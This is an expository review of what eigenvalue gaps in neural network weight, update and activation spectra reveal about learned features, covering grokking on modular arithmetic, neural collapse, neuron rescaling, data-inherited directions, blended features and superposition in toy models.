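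The outlier arises because the updates share a pattern across neurons even though their input directions are random. Each update is a multiple of vxᵀ, where vᵢ is the prediction error times neuron i's output weight and slope. The part of v that depends on the teacher points in similar directions across examples, while the part of x perpendicular to the teacher is new random noise in each example. If the pattern were exactly constant, the updates would sum to the outer product of that pattern and a weighted sum of noise vectors. The outlier is therefore real and has a consistent pattern across neurons, but its input direction depends on which examples the network happened to see.

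When Demir and Doğan halved the number of inputs and neurons, the first eigenvalue roughly halved too, so its contribution per neuron stayed nearly constant. The outlier is therefore not a side effect of small size. Its contribution per neuron was about 5.5% of the average squared weight outside the teacher's direction and 40% of the average squared weight along it.

From these figures, the squared weight along the teacher's direction is roughly 63.3/0.40 ≈ 158. The teacher and noise parts could well merge in the full weight matrix. Their patterns across neurons probably both resemble the output weights, and if the two patterns were identical, the layer would have a single outlier whose input direction had an overlap of about 158/(158 + 63) ≈ 0.71 with the teacher. The neuron-side eigenvector would not reveal the noise in that direction. Repeating the run with different examples would reveal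 it, because the noise would change while the teacher's part stayed the same.

Demir and Doğan argue that the extra structure increases test error because it makes the network's output vary with inputs unrelated to the target. In their simulations, a network did better than one trained normally when its weights were held fixed outside the teacher's direction. As they point out, the fixed network also avoided a general growth of the weights outside that direction, so the improvement may not come from removing the outlier. Their proofs require a smoother activation function than the ReLU used in these simulations.

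### Many outputs change the whole bulk

The rank-one update was for a network with one output. With C outputs, each contributes its own term, so the first step adds at most C directions. Lauditi and colleagues also solve the later steps for deep linear networks. There, the learned directions depend on the initial random weights, so standard outlier theory, which assumes independence, doesn't apply. When C is small and fixed, C eigenvalues separate from the bulk and the rest of the spectrum keeps its shape. One eigenvalue dominates when C = 1 or when one output direction is much stronger than the others.

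When C is comparable to the width of the layer, the updates affect a large share of the directions, and counting outliers makes little sense. Lauditi and colleagues observed this in an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which has far more classes than CIFAR-10. In an early layer, most of the bulk shifted towards smaller values, while a tail grew beyond the upper edge. The effect was stronger in small GPT-style language models trained on 4 billion tokens. These models have one output for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in their vocabulary, and a width of, for example, 768. After training, their weights could not be described by a fixed bulk with a few outliers.

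A calculation for a linear model with as many outputs as the layer has units reproduces the effect, but so far it covers only one gradient step. The language models and image classifiers also differ in many other ways, including the amount and variety of their data, so the number of outputs is still only a possible explanation.

A small network isn't necessarily in the simple regime, because that depends on the number of outputs relative to the width. A layer of 64 neurons that feeds 100 output classes can receive updates in all 64 of its neuron-side directions from the first step. If such a layer has one eigenvalue far above the rest, the number of outputs can't explain it, so it makes sense to look first for something that all the outputs share, such as a common drift or a strong direction in the inputs.

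## What spectra showed in small networks that were already understood

Before computing a spectrum, researchers may already know how many classes a small network was trained on, whether the labels mean anything, or even the algorithm the network learns. They can then check what the first gap between eigenvalues corresponds to. Often the informative gap is further down the spectrum, or in the spectrum of a different matrix.

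### Counting outliers in a classifier

In a classifier with K equally common classes, each class has a mean activation vector in the last hidden layer. After the overall average is subtracted, the K class means of a well-trained classifier tend to have equal lengths and equal angles between them, like vectors from the center of a regular simplex to its corners. The simplex is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described this tendency in 2020 and named it neural collapse.

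The K vectors add up to zero, so they span only K − 1 dimensions. Swapping two classes leaves the simplex unchanged, so no direction within those dimensions is special, and the class means vary equally along all of them. If each mean has length ℓ and the activations within a class have variance s² in every direction, the activation covariance has K − 1 eigenvalues equal to

ℓ²/(K − 1) + s²,

and all the others equal s².

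With ℓ² = 9 and s² = 0.2, a two-class network has one eigenvalue of 9.2 above a floor of 0.2, a ratio of 46. A ten-class network with equally long class means has nine eigenvalues of 1.2 above the same floor. The ratio of its first eigenvalue to its second is 1, and the only gap, a ratio of 6, comes after the ninth. A two-class problem should therefore produce a single outlier, but a single outlier in a ten-class problem needs an explanation.

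An unusually large first eigenvalue may appear because the analyst forgot to subtract the mean activations, or because the classes are not equally common. Suppose half the examples belong to one of ten classes and the other nine share the rest equally. If the class means still form a regular simplex, the first eigenvalue of the variation between classes is five times each of the next eight. This gap comes from how often each class occurs, and the network may still represent all ten equally well.

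A similar count applies to the weights early in training. With C outputs, the first gradient step adds at most C main directions to a hidden layer. In a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the output errors add up to zero for every example, so the step adds at most C − 1. Later steps can add more directions, so the count is less reliable for a fully trained network.

### Image classifiers

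No one fully understands what even a small image classifier computes, but experimenters know the number of classes and can control whether the labels are real. Martin and Mahoney trained small classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and found a few outlier eigenvalues, which is consistent with the number of classes. But they also moved one small network's spectrum from nearly random, to a bulk with outliers, to a heavy tail by varying only the batch size, the number of examples used for each training step. The classes stayed the same, so the number of outliers cannot depend on the classes alone.

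Thamm and colleagues also located the learned part of the weights at the top of the spectrum. Martin and Mahoney had described the heavy tails of large networks as power laws, but Thamm and colleagues found that a power law did not generally fit the large singular values. Neither result shows what the outlying directions represent.

Yunis and colleagues later added a control with random labels, which left the network nothing general to learn. They trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with random ones, and both versions reached zero training error. The effective rank of the inner layers was low with the true labels and much higher with the random ones. This was probably because images in a real class share properties that a few directions can capture, whereas random labels force the network to memorise each image separately. So the concentration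 of the weights depended on the labels as well as the images. Effective rank does not show how many directions stood out, so the experiment is not evidence that a single direction dominated.

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, tested a stronger claim, that the weight covariance contains nearly everything a layer has learned. They used scattering networks, in which the spatial filters are fixed and training changes only how the network combines their outputs. If S is the covariance of a layer's weights, their model writes the weight matrix as

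W = Z S^½,

where the entries of Z are independent random numbers. Training on CIFAR-10 nearly preserved the random matrix Z from initialization and changed mainly S.

Guth and colleagues tested this by estimating S for each layer of a trained network and combining it with new random matrices Z to build new networks, without training the hidden layers further. They first had to rotate each new layer's covariance, because the randomly drawn neurons in the layer below represent the same information along different axes. When the layers were wide enough, the new networks classified images about as accurately as the trained ones. No individual neuron matters much in such a network, and the researchers interpret the eigenvectors of S as the learned features.

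This is the best evidence among these image studies that a weight covariance can summarise learning, but it supports using the whole matrix rather than only its first eigenvalue. The covariances were approximately low-rank, which still allows for many important directions. Guth and colleagues also say that this version of their model appears too restrictive to describe all trained networks. The principal components of each layer's input activations closely approximated the leading weight directions, so an analyst could recover much of the learned subspace without labels. A large eigenvalue in S therefore does not show that its direction is specific to the task.

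### The known solution for modular addition

In addition modulo 97, a network receives two integers a and b from 0 to 96 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 97. Small networks trained on some of the 9,409 possible pairs can grok this task, reaching nearly 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs thousands of steps after fitting the training pairs.

The solution that Neel Nanda and co-workers found in such networks uses sines and cosines. Choose a whole-number frequency ω and let θ = 2πω/97. The network represents a by cos θa and sin θa, which place it on a circle, and represents b in the same way. It can then combine them through the identity

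cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

and the matching identity for the sine. From these it can give each candidate answer c the score

cos θ(a + b − c).

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The wrong answers that score almost as high differ from one frequency to another, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer and the rest.

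This solution predicts a particular spectrum for the embedding, the weight matrix with one row for each number. For one frequency, row a is

cos(θa) u + sin(θa) v,

where u and v are perpendicular directions. Over the 97 rows, the squared cosines add up to 48.5, the squared sines do too, and the products of the two cancel. The input-side matrix therefore has eigenvalues 48.5|u|² and 48.5|v|². Modular addition treats all numbers alike, so the similarity between two rows should depend only on the difference between their numbers. This happens only when u and v have the same length, which makes the two eigenvalues equal.

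Real training starts from random weights and uses a random subset of pairs, so the match is only approximate. But a sine and cosine of the same frequency should still have similar eigenvalues. If a network uses two frequencies and one is three times as strong, its eigenvalues are proportional to 3, 3, 1 and 1, and the informative gaps come after the second and the fourth. A test that used only the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second would find no gap, even if the network had learned the solution perfectly. Centring makes no difference, because each wave sums to zero over the 97 numbers.

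### Falling rank and weight decay

Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition and tracked the effective rank of all its weight matrices. The amount of training data and the weight decay both affected the result.

| Share of pairs used for training | Weight decay | Generalisation | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | None during the run | Stays high |
| 30% | 1.0 | Sudden and late | Falls at the same time |
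| 70% | None | Gradual | Falls gradually |
| 90% | None | Early | Falls from the start |

With 30% of the data, the network memorised without weight decay and grokked with it, and low rank appeared only in the run that grokked. With 90%, low rank appeared without weight decay, so low rank does not require it. The 70% run used training settings from a different study, so it is not cleanly comparable with the others.

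The falling rank matches the known solution, since five frequencies, for example, would occupy only ten directions of the embedding. It does not show that one direction dominates, and the sine-cosine pairs are a reason to expect that none does. The formula Yunis and colleagues give for effective rank omits the exponential in the usual definition, so their values are not comparable with most other values called effective rank.

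The sizes of the singular values were a poor guide to generalisation. The grokked network and the one trained on 90% of the data both generalised, but most of the grokked network's singular values were near zero, while the other network had many above 1 and a larger maximum. Weight decay had removed the small singular values from the grokked network, whereas the other network still had them alongside much larger ones.

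Yunis and colleagues also compared the singular vectors of the embedding with those of the first attention matrix, rank by rank. The two first aligned in the middle ranks, and the alignment moved towards the top ranks as training continued. An analyst who recorded only the first eigenvector from the start would probably have followed the wrong direction for much of the run.

### The spectrum of the updates

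In several 2026 preprints, Yongzhong Xu looked for signs of grokking in the matrix of recent weight updates, which describes how the weights are moving rather than how large they are. For one of them, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu trained a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 parameters on six operations modulo 97. Each operation was run with three random seeds, with and without weight decay, for a total of 36 runs. With weight decay, the network grokked a + b, a − b, a × b and a² + b². It did not grok a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab, where test accuracy never exceeded 78%.

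*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) reports that the difference between the second and third eigenvalues for updates to the attention weights, λ₂ − λ₃, fell by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 grokking runs. It fell in only 1 of 24 control conditions.

That is a striking separation, but 18 of the 24 controls had no weight decay, so comparing them with the grokking runs can't separate the effect of grokking from that of weight decay. Only six controls kept the weight decay and failed to grok, and these covered two operations. The preprints also disagree about the exception: Xu later counted it among those six, but the earlier paper places it among the runs without weight decay and describes it as grokking late, at step 41,700. If that run did grok, the fall in the gap was a correct detection rather than a false alarm.

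A difference between eigenvalues also depends on the overall size of the updates. Suppose the first three eigenvalues are 20, 15 and 1. If every update becomes about 6.3 times shorter, the eigenvalues shrink by a factor of 40, because they scale with squared length. The difference λ₂ − λ₃ then falls from 14 to 0.35, although the updates are spread over the three directions exactly as before. Ratios avoid this problem. At the position Xu identified as the main gap, the ratio of successive singular values before grokking was 1.40 with weight decay and 2.83 in the matched runs without it, or about 2 and 8 as eigenvalue ratios. Surprisingly, the runs that mostly just memorised had the larger gap. Xu attributes this to memorisation producing very similar updates.

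Xu's definition of the main gap varies too. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* places the gap at the largest ratio between successive singular values, but also at the ratio that best tracks the validation loss. For GPT-2, the first rule puts the gap after the second singular value and the other after the third. The modular arithmetic analyses use weighted ratios because the unweighted rule was unstable. The window is 10 updates in some analyses and 20 in others.

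Xu interprets a fall in λ₂ − λ₃ as the top two directions separating from the rest, while *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) describes it as the updates collapsing onto one direction. The second interpretation fits the arithmetic better, since separation from the third eigenvalue would normally increase the difference. But without the ratios, a fall could also mean that every update has become smaller.

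These preprints all have the same author, and several appear to describe the same runs, so adding up their counts would overstate the evidence. Yunis and colleagues provide separate evidence that grokking coincides with a change in the weight spectrum, but they did not measure this gap in the updates.

### Do the update directions match the known solution?

An eigenvalue gap that coincides with grokking could belong to a direction unrelated to the solution. To check, Xu moved the attention weights a short distance along each leading update direction and recorded how much the network's internal state changed for every pair of inputs. For addition, averaging the squared change over all pairs with the same answer gives 97 numbers, one for each possible answer. A Fourier transform shows how much of the variation in these numbers belongs to each frequency. If the variation were spread evenly,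 each frequency would have a share of about 0.02.

| Operation | Strongest frequency in the first three directions | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 26, 26, 25 | 0.40 |
| a × b | 29, 29, 29 | 0.32 |
| a − b | 16, 6, 32 | 0.19 |
| a² + b² | No consistent frequency | About 0.15 |

The multiplication result depends on relabelling the numbers. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Powers of 3 work the same way modulo 7, where 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴. Their product is 3⁶ = 1, which agrees with 2 × 4 = 8, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. When Xu replaced each number with its exponent, the share for the first direction rose from 0.054 to 0.32. The same relabelling lowered the shares for addition, as expected if the frequencies reflect the task.

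For addition, there is a match, but it is loose. The first three directions had an average share of 0.29, compared with 0.18 for weaker ones, but the second direction's share (0.16) was lower than the fourth's (0.18). Squaring a response can double its frequency, which might have produced the wrong value, but the main component of the first direction's unsquared change also peaked at 26, with a share of 0.67.

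Subtraction is the more worrying case, because a network can solve it with almost the same identity as addition. The leading directions for subtraction had an average share of about 0.16, no higher than that of the weaker directions, which Xu reports as a negative result. For a² + b², none of the five sets of waves that Xu tried gave a clear frequency. Products of addition and multiplication waves did better than either kind alone, but explained only 16% of the variation in the response.

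The particular frequencies mean little by themselves because the task has no preferred frequency. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant preserves addition but changes the frequency of every wave, so two runs can produce different frequencies. It is therefore best to compare the frequencies in the update directions with those in the same network's embedding. Xu's plotted spectra all come from one seed, and repeating this comparison over several seeds would show whether the update directions match the solution each network learned.

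Xu's path covariances give weaker evidence of a single direction. In modular arithmetic, the first component of the attention weights' path held 68% to 83% of the variance. A long random walk gives about 61%, so these shares are only modestly higher, although Xu found that they were 5 to 20 standard deviations above those of simulated walks. In a second task, described below, the first component held 52% to 87%, so some values were lower than a long random walk would give.

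### When the gap opens after the network has generalised

The gap between the two largest values in a weight spectrum can appear before or after grokking. In one of Xu's addition runs, the top two singular values of a query matrix, which helps determine where each position attends, were nearly equal at step 1,700. One was clearly larger by step 2,800, and the network grokked at step 3,100. In a separate set of one-layer networks, the ratio of the first two eigenvalues rose only from about 1.6 to 2.0 by the time of grokking. The sine-cosine solution predicts pairs in the embedding but does not predict the structure of a query matrix, so it neither confirms nor rules out this gap.

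Xu then studied two tasks with words or symbols instead of numbers. In the Dyck task, a network reads a sequence of opening and closing brackets and outputs the nesting depth at each position. Xu trained a two-layer transformer with about 150,000 parameters on just 50 sequences. In SCAN, a transformer with about 1.5 million parameters, trained on 2,048 examples, translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The table gives Xu's reported ratios of the first two singular values of a query matrix, for three seeds in each condition, and the fall in λ₂ − λ₃ for the updates.

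| Task | Weight decay | Weight ratio at grokking | Weight ratio at the end | Fall in the update gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 1.0 | 1.09–1.19 | 1,756–3,187 | 4.5 to 48 times |
| SCAN | 1.0 | 1.02–1.11 | 6.3–12.4 | 31 to 50 times |
| Dyck | None | Did not grok | Below 1.2 | Gradual |
| SCAN | None | Did not grok | Below 1.1 | Gradual |

The gap in the weights opened while the gap in the updates closed. Both can happen at once because the gaps are in different matrices and at different positions. As weight decay keeps shrinking the minor directions, the first direction of the weights stands out more, while the updates change the weights less and less along the other directions. The update gap also fell in the runs without weight decay, but more slowly, as the networks settled into memorising their examples.

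At the moment of grokking, the weight gap was barely larger than in an untrained layer. In the Dyck network, the first two singular values started at about 1.39 and 1.36, a ratio of 1.02. A test for a dominant direction could easily have failed to find one in a network that had just solved its task. Xu concludes that the gap in these tasks results from weight decay acting on a network that already generalises.

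The training settings support that explanation. In the Dyck runs, weight decay multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step, which shrinks a direction that receives no gradient a thousandfold in about 6,900 steps. The runs lasted 20,000 steps, although the networks grokked within the first 1,400. The SCAN runs used a learning rate ten times smaller, so even a tenfold reduction would take about 23,000 steps. This could account for much of the difference between final ratios in the thousands and ratios near ten. The size of such a gap partly depends on how long training continued after the network had solved the task.

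The direction that survives probably does something useful, since some gradient must keep restoring it against the decay, but its meaning is harder to guess. In the Dyck task, it may not represent nesting depth, even though depth is a single running count, because a query matrix influences which positions the network reads and other matrices can carry the count. SCAN requires the network to keep track of several actions and how often to repeat them, yet its query matrix also ended with one leading direction. The number of outliers in a query matrix is therefore a poor guide to how many quantities the task requires.

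## When the spectrum misrepresents the features

The Dyck and SCAN runs suggest that the dominant direction can fail to match the task. This can happen when an eigenvalue gap comes from the scale of a single neuron's weights, from uneven data, or from several features that the first eigenvector mixes together. It can also happen when the network relies on a feature that never produces a gap.

### Rescaling one neuron

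Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so if we multiply all of a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function.

Rescaling a neuron can change the spectrum a great deal without changing the network's output. Suppose two ReLU neurons without biases have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights of 1. WᵀW is then the identity matrix, with eigenvalues (1, 1). If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the eigenvalues become (100, 1). This gap has nothing to do with what the network has learned, since rescaling the second neuron instead would have made the other direction dominant. The activation covariance has the same problem, because the variance of the rescaled neuron's output also grows by a factor of 100.

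*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that if a layer has no activation function, multiplying its weights by an invertible matrix M and the next layer's by M⁻¹ gives an identical model. With a suitable M, the layer's nonzero eigenvalues can take any positive values.

Training usually prevents extreme imbalances between the incoming and outgoing weights in ReLU networks. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 1 + 1 = 2 for the original neuron and 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 for the rescaled one. Among all versions of a neuron that compute the same function, the sum is smallest when the incoming weights w and the outgoing weight a satisfy |w|² = a².

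Gradient descent with small steps doesn't create an imbalance. Rescaling leaves the error unchanged, so the gradient has no component in the rescaling direction, and each step changes |w|² and a² by almost the same amount. Their difference therefore stays close to its starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. If the decay removes 0.1% of every weight per step, the difference falls a thousandfold in about 3,500 steps. Without weight decay, small starting weights still keep the difference small. Large steps and optimizers such as Adam can change the difference, so a gap is safer to interpret after comparing |w|² with a².

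In a balanced neuron, |w|² equals |w||a|, the product that determines how strongly the neuron can affect the output. Rescaling the neuron cannot change this product, so the eigenvalues of a balanced layer are more meaningful than those of an arbitrary layer.

For a network with a single output, the analyst can also remove the effect of rescaling exactly, by weighting each neuron's contribution to WᵀW by its squared outgoing weight:

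Σ aᵢ² wᵢwᵢᵀ.

In the example, the rescaled neuron contributes 0.1² × 100 = 1, so the eigenvalues return to (1, 1). The weighted matrix still doesn't account for cancellation between neurons. If two neurons have the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of 1 and −1, they cancel in the output but still give the matrix a large eigenvalue. Averaging the outer product of the output's gradient with respect to the input gives a matrix that avoids both problems, because it depends only on the function the network computes.

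### Gaps inherited from the data

An untrained layer can have a large gap between the eigenvalues of its activation covariance only because its inputs vary unevenly. Suppose 32 linear neurons receive 128 inputs through random weights of variance 1/128. If the inputs have variance 100 along one direction and 1 along all others, the first eigenvalue is about 26 and the second is just over 2. Running the untrained network on the same probe inputs reveals this kind of gap.

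Training can also write the data's dominant direction into the weights, which is harder to detect. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, analyse a linear network with two layers of weights. Its inputs have variance 1 + ρ along a direction μ and 1 along every other, and its target is β·x, where β is a different unit direction. When the starting weights are small, the first layer initially grows along the correlation between input and output. With Σ for the input covariance and A for the cosine of the angle between μ and β, this correlation is

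Σβ = β + ρAμ.

Their simulation used ρ = 20 and A = 0.3, which gives the direction β + 6μ, with an overlap of 0.98 with μ and only 0.19 with β. An analyst who took the first eigenvector at this stage would recover the direction in which the data vary most, and very little of the target.

The training error doesn't show that the early dominant direction differs from β. At these settings, growth along the early direction alone can remove about 70% of the initial error, so a dominant direction appears just as the network improves sharply. The weights turn towards β later. The eigenvalue ratio doesn't distinguish the two stages either, because the weights stay close to a single direction throughout, even as that direction changes.

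This process requires the data's dominant direction μ to be related to the target direction β. If the two are perpendicular, A is zero and the early weights grow along β alone. Training steps that are too large, by contrast, can imprint the inputs' leading direction on the weights even when training fails to find a good solution.

Linear autoencoders are an extreme case of inheritance. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller hidden layer. Without an activation function, it can do no better than store the data's principal components, as Elhage and colleagues note. Suppose three independent inputs have mean zero and variances 9, 4 and 1, and the network has one hidden unit. The best network keeps the first input and has an average squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. WᵀW then has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and principal component analysis of the inputs would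 give its eigenvector without any training.

Suppose the network has two hidden units, encodes with W and decodes with Wᵀ. At the end of training, the eigenvalues of WᵀW are 1, 1 and 0, whatever the variances of the data were. A gap between the first two appears only during training, because the weights grow faster along directions with more variance. The eigenvalues of the hidden activations' covariance, 9 and 4, still reflect the difference in variance.

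A direction inherited from the data may still be useful to the network, but its large eigenvalue is not evidence that training discovered it.

### Blended directions

Eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are perpendicular, and features need not be. Suppose a layer's activations contain two independent features, each with variance 1, along unit directions f₁ and f₂ that are 60 degrees apart. The covariance matrix is

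f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ,

and its nonzero eigenvalues are 1 + cos 60° = 1.5 and 1 − cos 60° = 0.5. The first eigenvector points along f₁ + f₂, halfway between the features, and has an overlap of 0.75 with each. The second points along f₁ − f₂ and has an overlap of 0.25 with each. Neither eigenvector is a feature, although the first eigenvalue is three times the second.

The gap between the eigenvalues widens as the features get closer together. When the features are 20 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are 1.94 and 0.06, a ratio of about 32. An analyst would see strong evidence of one dominant direction, even though the network has two features. The difference between those features lies along the second eigenvector, which most summaries would discard.

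If one feature is much stronger, the first eigenvector moves towards it. With variances of 4 and 1 and the same angle of 60 degrees, the first eigenvector is only 7 degrees from the stronger feature. A dominant eigenvector is therefore a fair approximation to a feature that far outweighs everything overlapping with it, but the spectrum alone doesn't show whether there is such a feature.

When two perpendicular features are equally strong, the eigenvectors may not line up with them. The variance is the same in every direction in the plane they span, so any two perpendicular axes in that plane are equally valid eigenvectors. Tiny changes to the covariance matrix, such as those between checkpoints, can then rotate the eigenvectors to any angle in the plane. For example, adding 0.001 to the off-diagonal entries of the 2 by 2 identity matrix changes the eigenvalues only to 1.001 and 0.999, but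 puts both eigenvectors at 45 degrees to the features.

This ambiguity is harmless for the sine and cosine pairs in modular addition, because any rotation of a pair gives another pair of waves with the same frequency. But if two features are unrelated, a rotation mixes them even though the network may keep them separate. In that case only the plane is reliable, and finding the features within it requires other evidence.

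Sometimes the network itself blends features. Elhage and colleagues found that when a small network has room for only one of two correlated features a and b, it represents their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and does not represent (a − b)/√2. They demonstrated this with six features in three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active together but with unrelated strengths. When features were very rarely active, the network stored the six directions as a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As features became active more often, the members of each pair gradually merged.

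If a network has merged features a and b, the direction halfway between them is the correct description. The top eigenvector would be similar in a network that still separates them, so the analyst has to check whether the network's output can distinguish a from b.

### A well-learned feature with little variance

A weak signal can fall below the outlier threshold and have no detectable effect on the first eigenvalue. Even a feature the network has learned perfectly can go unnoticed if another feature accounts for far more of the variance.

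In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this by training small networks to compute two properties of the same list of binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard property was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The hard property depends on all four inputs because changing any one reverses the answer. The remaining inputs were random noise. The two properties were independent, each was true for half of the examples, and each had its own output.

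The networks had four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 neurons. After training, they reported both properties perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then used each property's value to predict the activations of the last hidden layer by linear regression, and measured the share of the total variance that it explained. For a property that is true half the time, this share is

|d|² / (4 × total variance),

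where d is the difference between the average activation vector when the property is true and when it is false.

*Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy property accounts for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. The network uses both in the same way, since each output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. A tenfold difference in variance makes d about 3.2 times as long for the easy property, and the output layer can compensate with larger weights along the hard property's direction.

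Principal component analysis of this layer therefore mostly shows the easy property. On a plot of the first two components, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy property, and the hard one had little visible effect. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy property but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard property rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Dropping the top components instead damaged the easy property first.

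Adding more easy properties made the hard one more difficult to find. In plots from networks with one easy property, the hard one separated the activations along the third component. Each additional easy property moved it down one component, so with four it appeared on the sixth. In a network with dozens of easy properties, a plot of the leading components would probably not show it.

The researchers also confirmed that the measured directions affect the output. Adding or subtracting a large enough multiple of d for one property reversed the network's answer about that property on every test input. The answers about the other property stayed the same, except after an extremely large change along the hard direction. Reversing the answer about the hard property took a smaller change than reversing the answer about the easy one, as expected from the difference in variance.

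In this experiment, the dominant direction really is a feature. The mistake would be to conclude that the network does little else.

The imbalance arises partly because networks learn the easy property first, though training on the hard property beforehand narrowed the difference without removing it. A network can also represent the hard property in more ways, because it can carry various intermediate combinations of the four inputs. When Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance explained by all patterns of those inputs, the difference disappeared in networks that had learned the hard property first but remained large in networks that had learned both together.

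Some of the easy property's advantage exists before training. A linear classifier could read the property from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. In the main experiments, the researchers also copied the easy input across four positions, which gives the data four times as much variance along that direction as along a single input. But the copying wasn't the main cause, since networks with only one copy showed a similar, slightly smaller difference. The variance along the easy direction also kept growing long after the network had learned the easy property, especially while it was learning the hard one. So growth in a dominant direction late in training isn't a sign that the network is still learning the corresponding feature.

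In a separate experiment, a property that was true in 10% of examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one that was true in 50%. Part of this difference is arithmetic. A property that is true with probability p contributes p(1 − p)|d|² to the variance, where |d| is the distance between the mean activations with and without the property. If the network separates both properties by the same distance, the common one contributes 0.25|d|² and the rare one contributes 0.09|d|².

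The preference for easy features is common but not universal. Deeper networks showed it more strongly, and width made little difference. But with moderate dropout, networks trained to convergence with Adam slightly favoured the hard property, although the easy one had dominated earlier in training. In image classifiers with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, an object's shape explained more variance than its colour, even though the networks learned colour first. Placing other objects in the image reversed this. The largest eigenvalue may therefore not belong to the simplest feature.

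Which feature explains the most variance can also depend on the layer. The researchers trained transformers to answer several questions about sequences of brackets. The maximum nesting depth explained the most variance in the last layer of the encoder, the part that reads the input, but in the last layer before the output, the most variance was explained by the type of the first bracket, which a model can identify without tracking the nesting.

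These biases make agreement between training runs less informative. Lampinen and colleagues compared how different networks arranged the same inputs. A network trained on both an easy and a hard task arranged them very similarly to networks trained only on the easy task, and very differently from networks trained only on the hard one. So if the first eigenvector is the same in every run, the runs probably share their easiest or most common feature, but they may represent harder ones differently.

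Switching to another method doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers often use to break activations into features, are trained to minimize squared reconstruction error. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this also rewards capturing high-variance features first.

### More features than dimensions

In the cases so far, there were enough dimensions for each feature to have its own, even if the network did not arrange them that way. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the number of large eigenvalues no longer corresponds to the number of features.

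Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in networks simple enough to draw. Each entry of the input x is a feature by definition. It is usually zero, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a few hidden dimensions, h = Wx, and reconstructs it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where b is a list of constants. Column i of W is the direction in the hidden layer that represents feature i.

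When a network has five features and two hidden dimensions, how many features it stores depends on how often they are active. If they are always active and differ in importance, the network stores the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and ignores the rest. It stores all five when they are equally important and each is active only 5% of the time, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

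The ReLU makes this possible. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reconstruction before the constants and the ReLU is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and slightly negative constants reduce the unwanted positive ones. The method fails when several features are active at once, but if features are rare, this happens too seldom to outweigh the benefit.

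For five unit directions in a pentagon, the neuron-side matrix is

WWᵀ = 2.5 I,

where I is the 2 by 2 identity matrix. Both nonzero eigenvalues are 2.5. The ratio between them is 1, and because they are equal, the eigenvectors are arbitrary. An analyst who looked for a dominant direction would find none, and one who counted the nonzero eigenvalues would conclude that the layer has two features. The activations are no more helpful, because independent features of equal variance give an activation covariance that is also a multiple of the identity.

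The table lists other arrangements of unit-length features. The last column uses Elhage and colleagues' measure of dimensions per feature. For a unit-length feature, this is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's overlaps with all features, including itself.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Nonzero eigenvalues | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular pair | 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
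| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Two perpendicular pairs of opposites | 4 | 2 | 2, 2 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2/5 |
| Triangle and a perpendicular pair of opposites | 5 | 3 | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2/3 and 1/2 |

The eigenvalues in each row add up to the number of features, because each feature contributes its squared length of 1. The sum is a useful count in these toy networks, since training keeps the length of each stored feature close to 1. In other networks the lengths are unknown, so the sum may not match the number of features. For example, two perpendicular features, each with squared length 2.5, have the same spectrum as the pentagon.

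A network can also lose a feature without any change in the eigenvalue ratio. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features much rarer than the others, the pentagon first changed shape and then suddenly became two pairs of opposite vectors, with the rare feature no longer represented. If the feature vectors have unit length, the eigenvalues fall from (2.5, 2.5) to (2, 2), and their ratio stays at 1.

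Superposition can even look like noise. Suppose a layer stores 128 features of length one in 32 dimensions, and their directions are random. Its weight matrix W is then essentially a random 32 by 128 matrix, and the eigenvalues of WWᵀ fill a bulk from about 1 to 9, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts. All the tests against chance would correctly find no outliers, although every column of W represents a feature. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained arranged their features in more orderly geometric patterns, but the researchers suspect these patterns are at least partly specific to their model.

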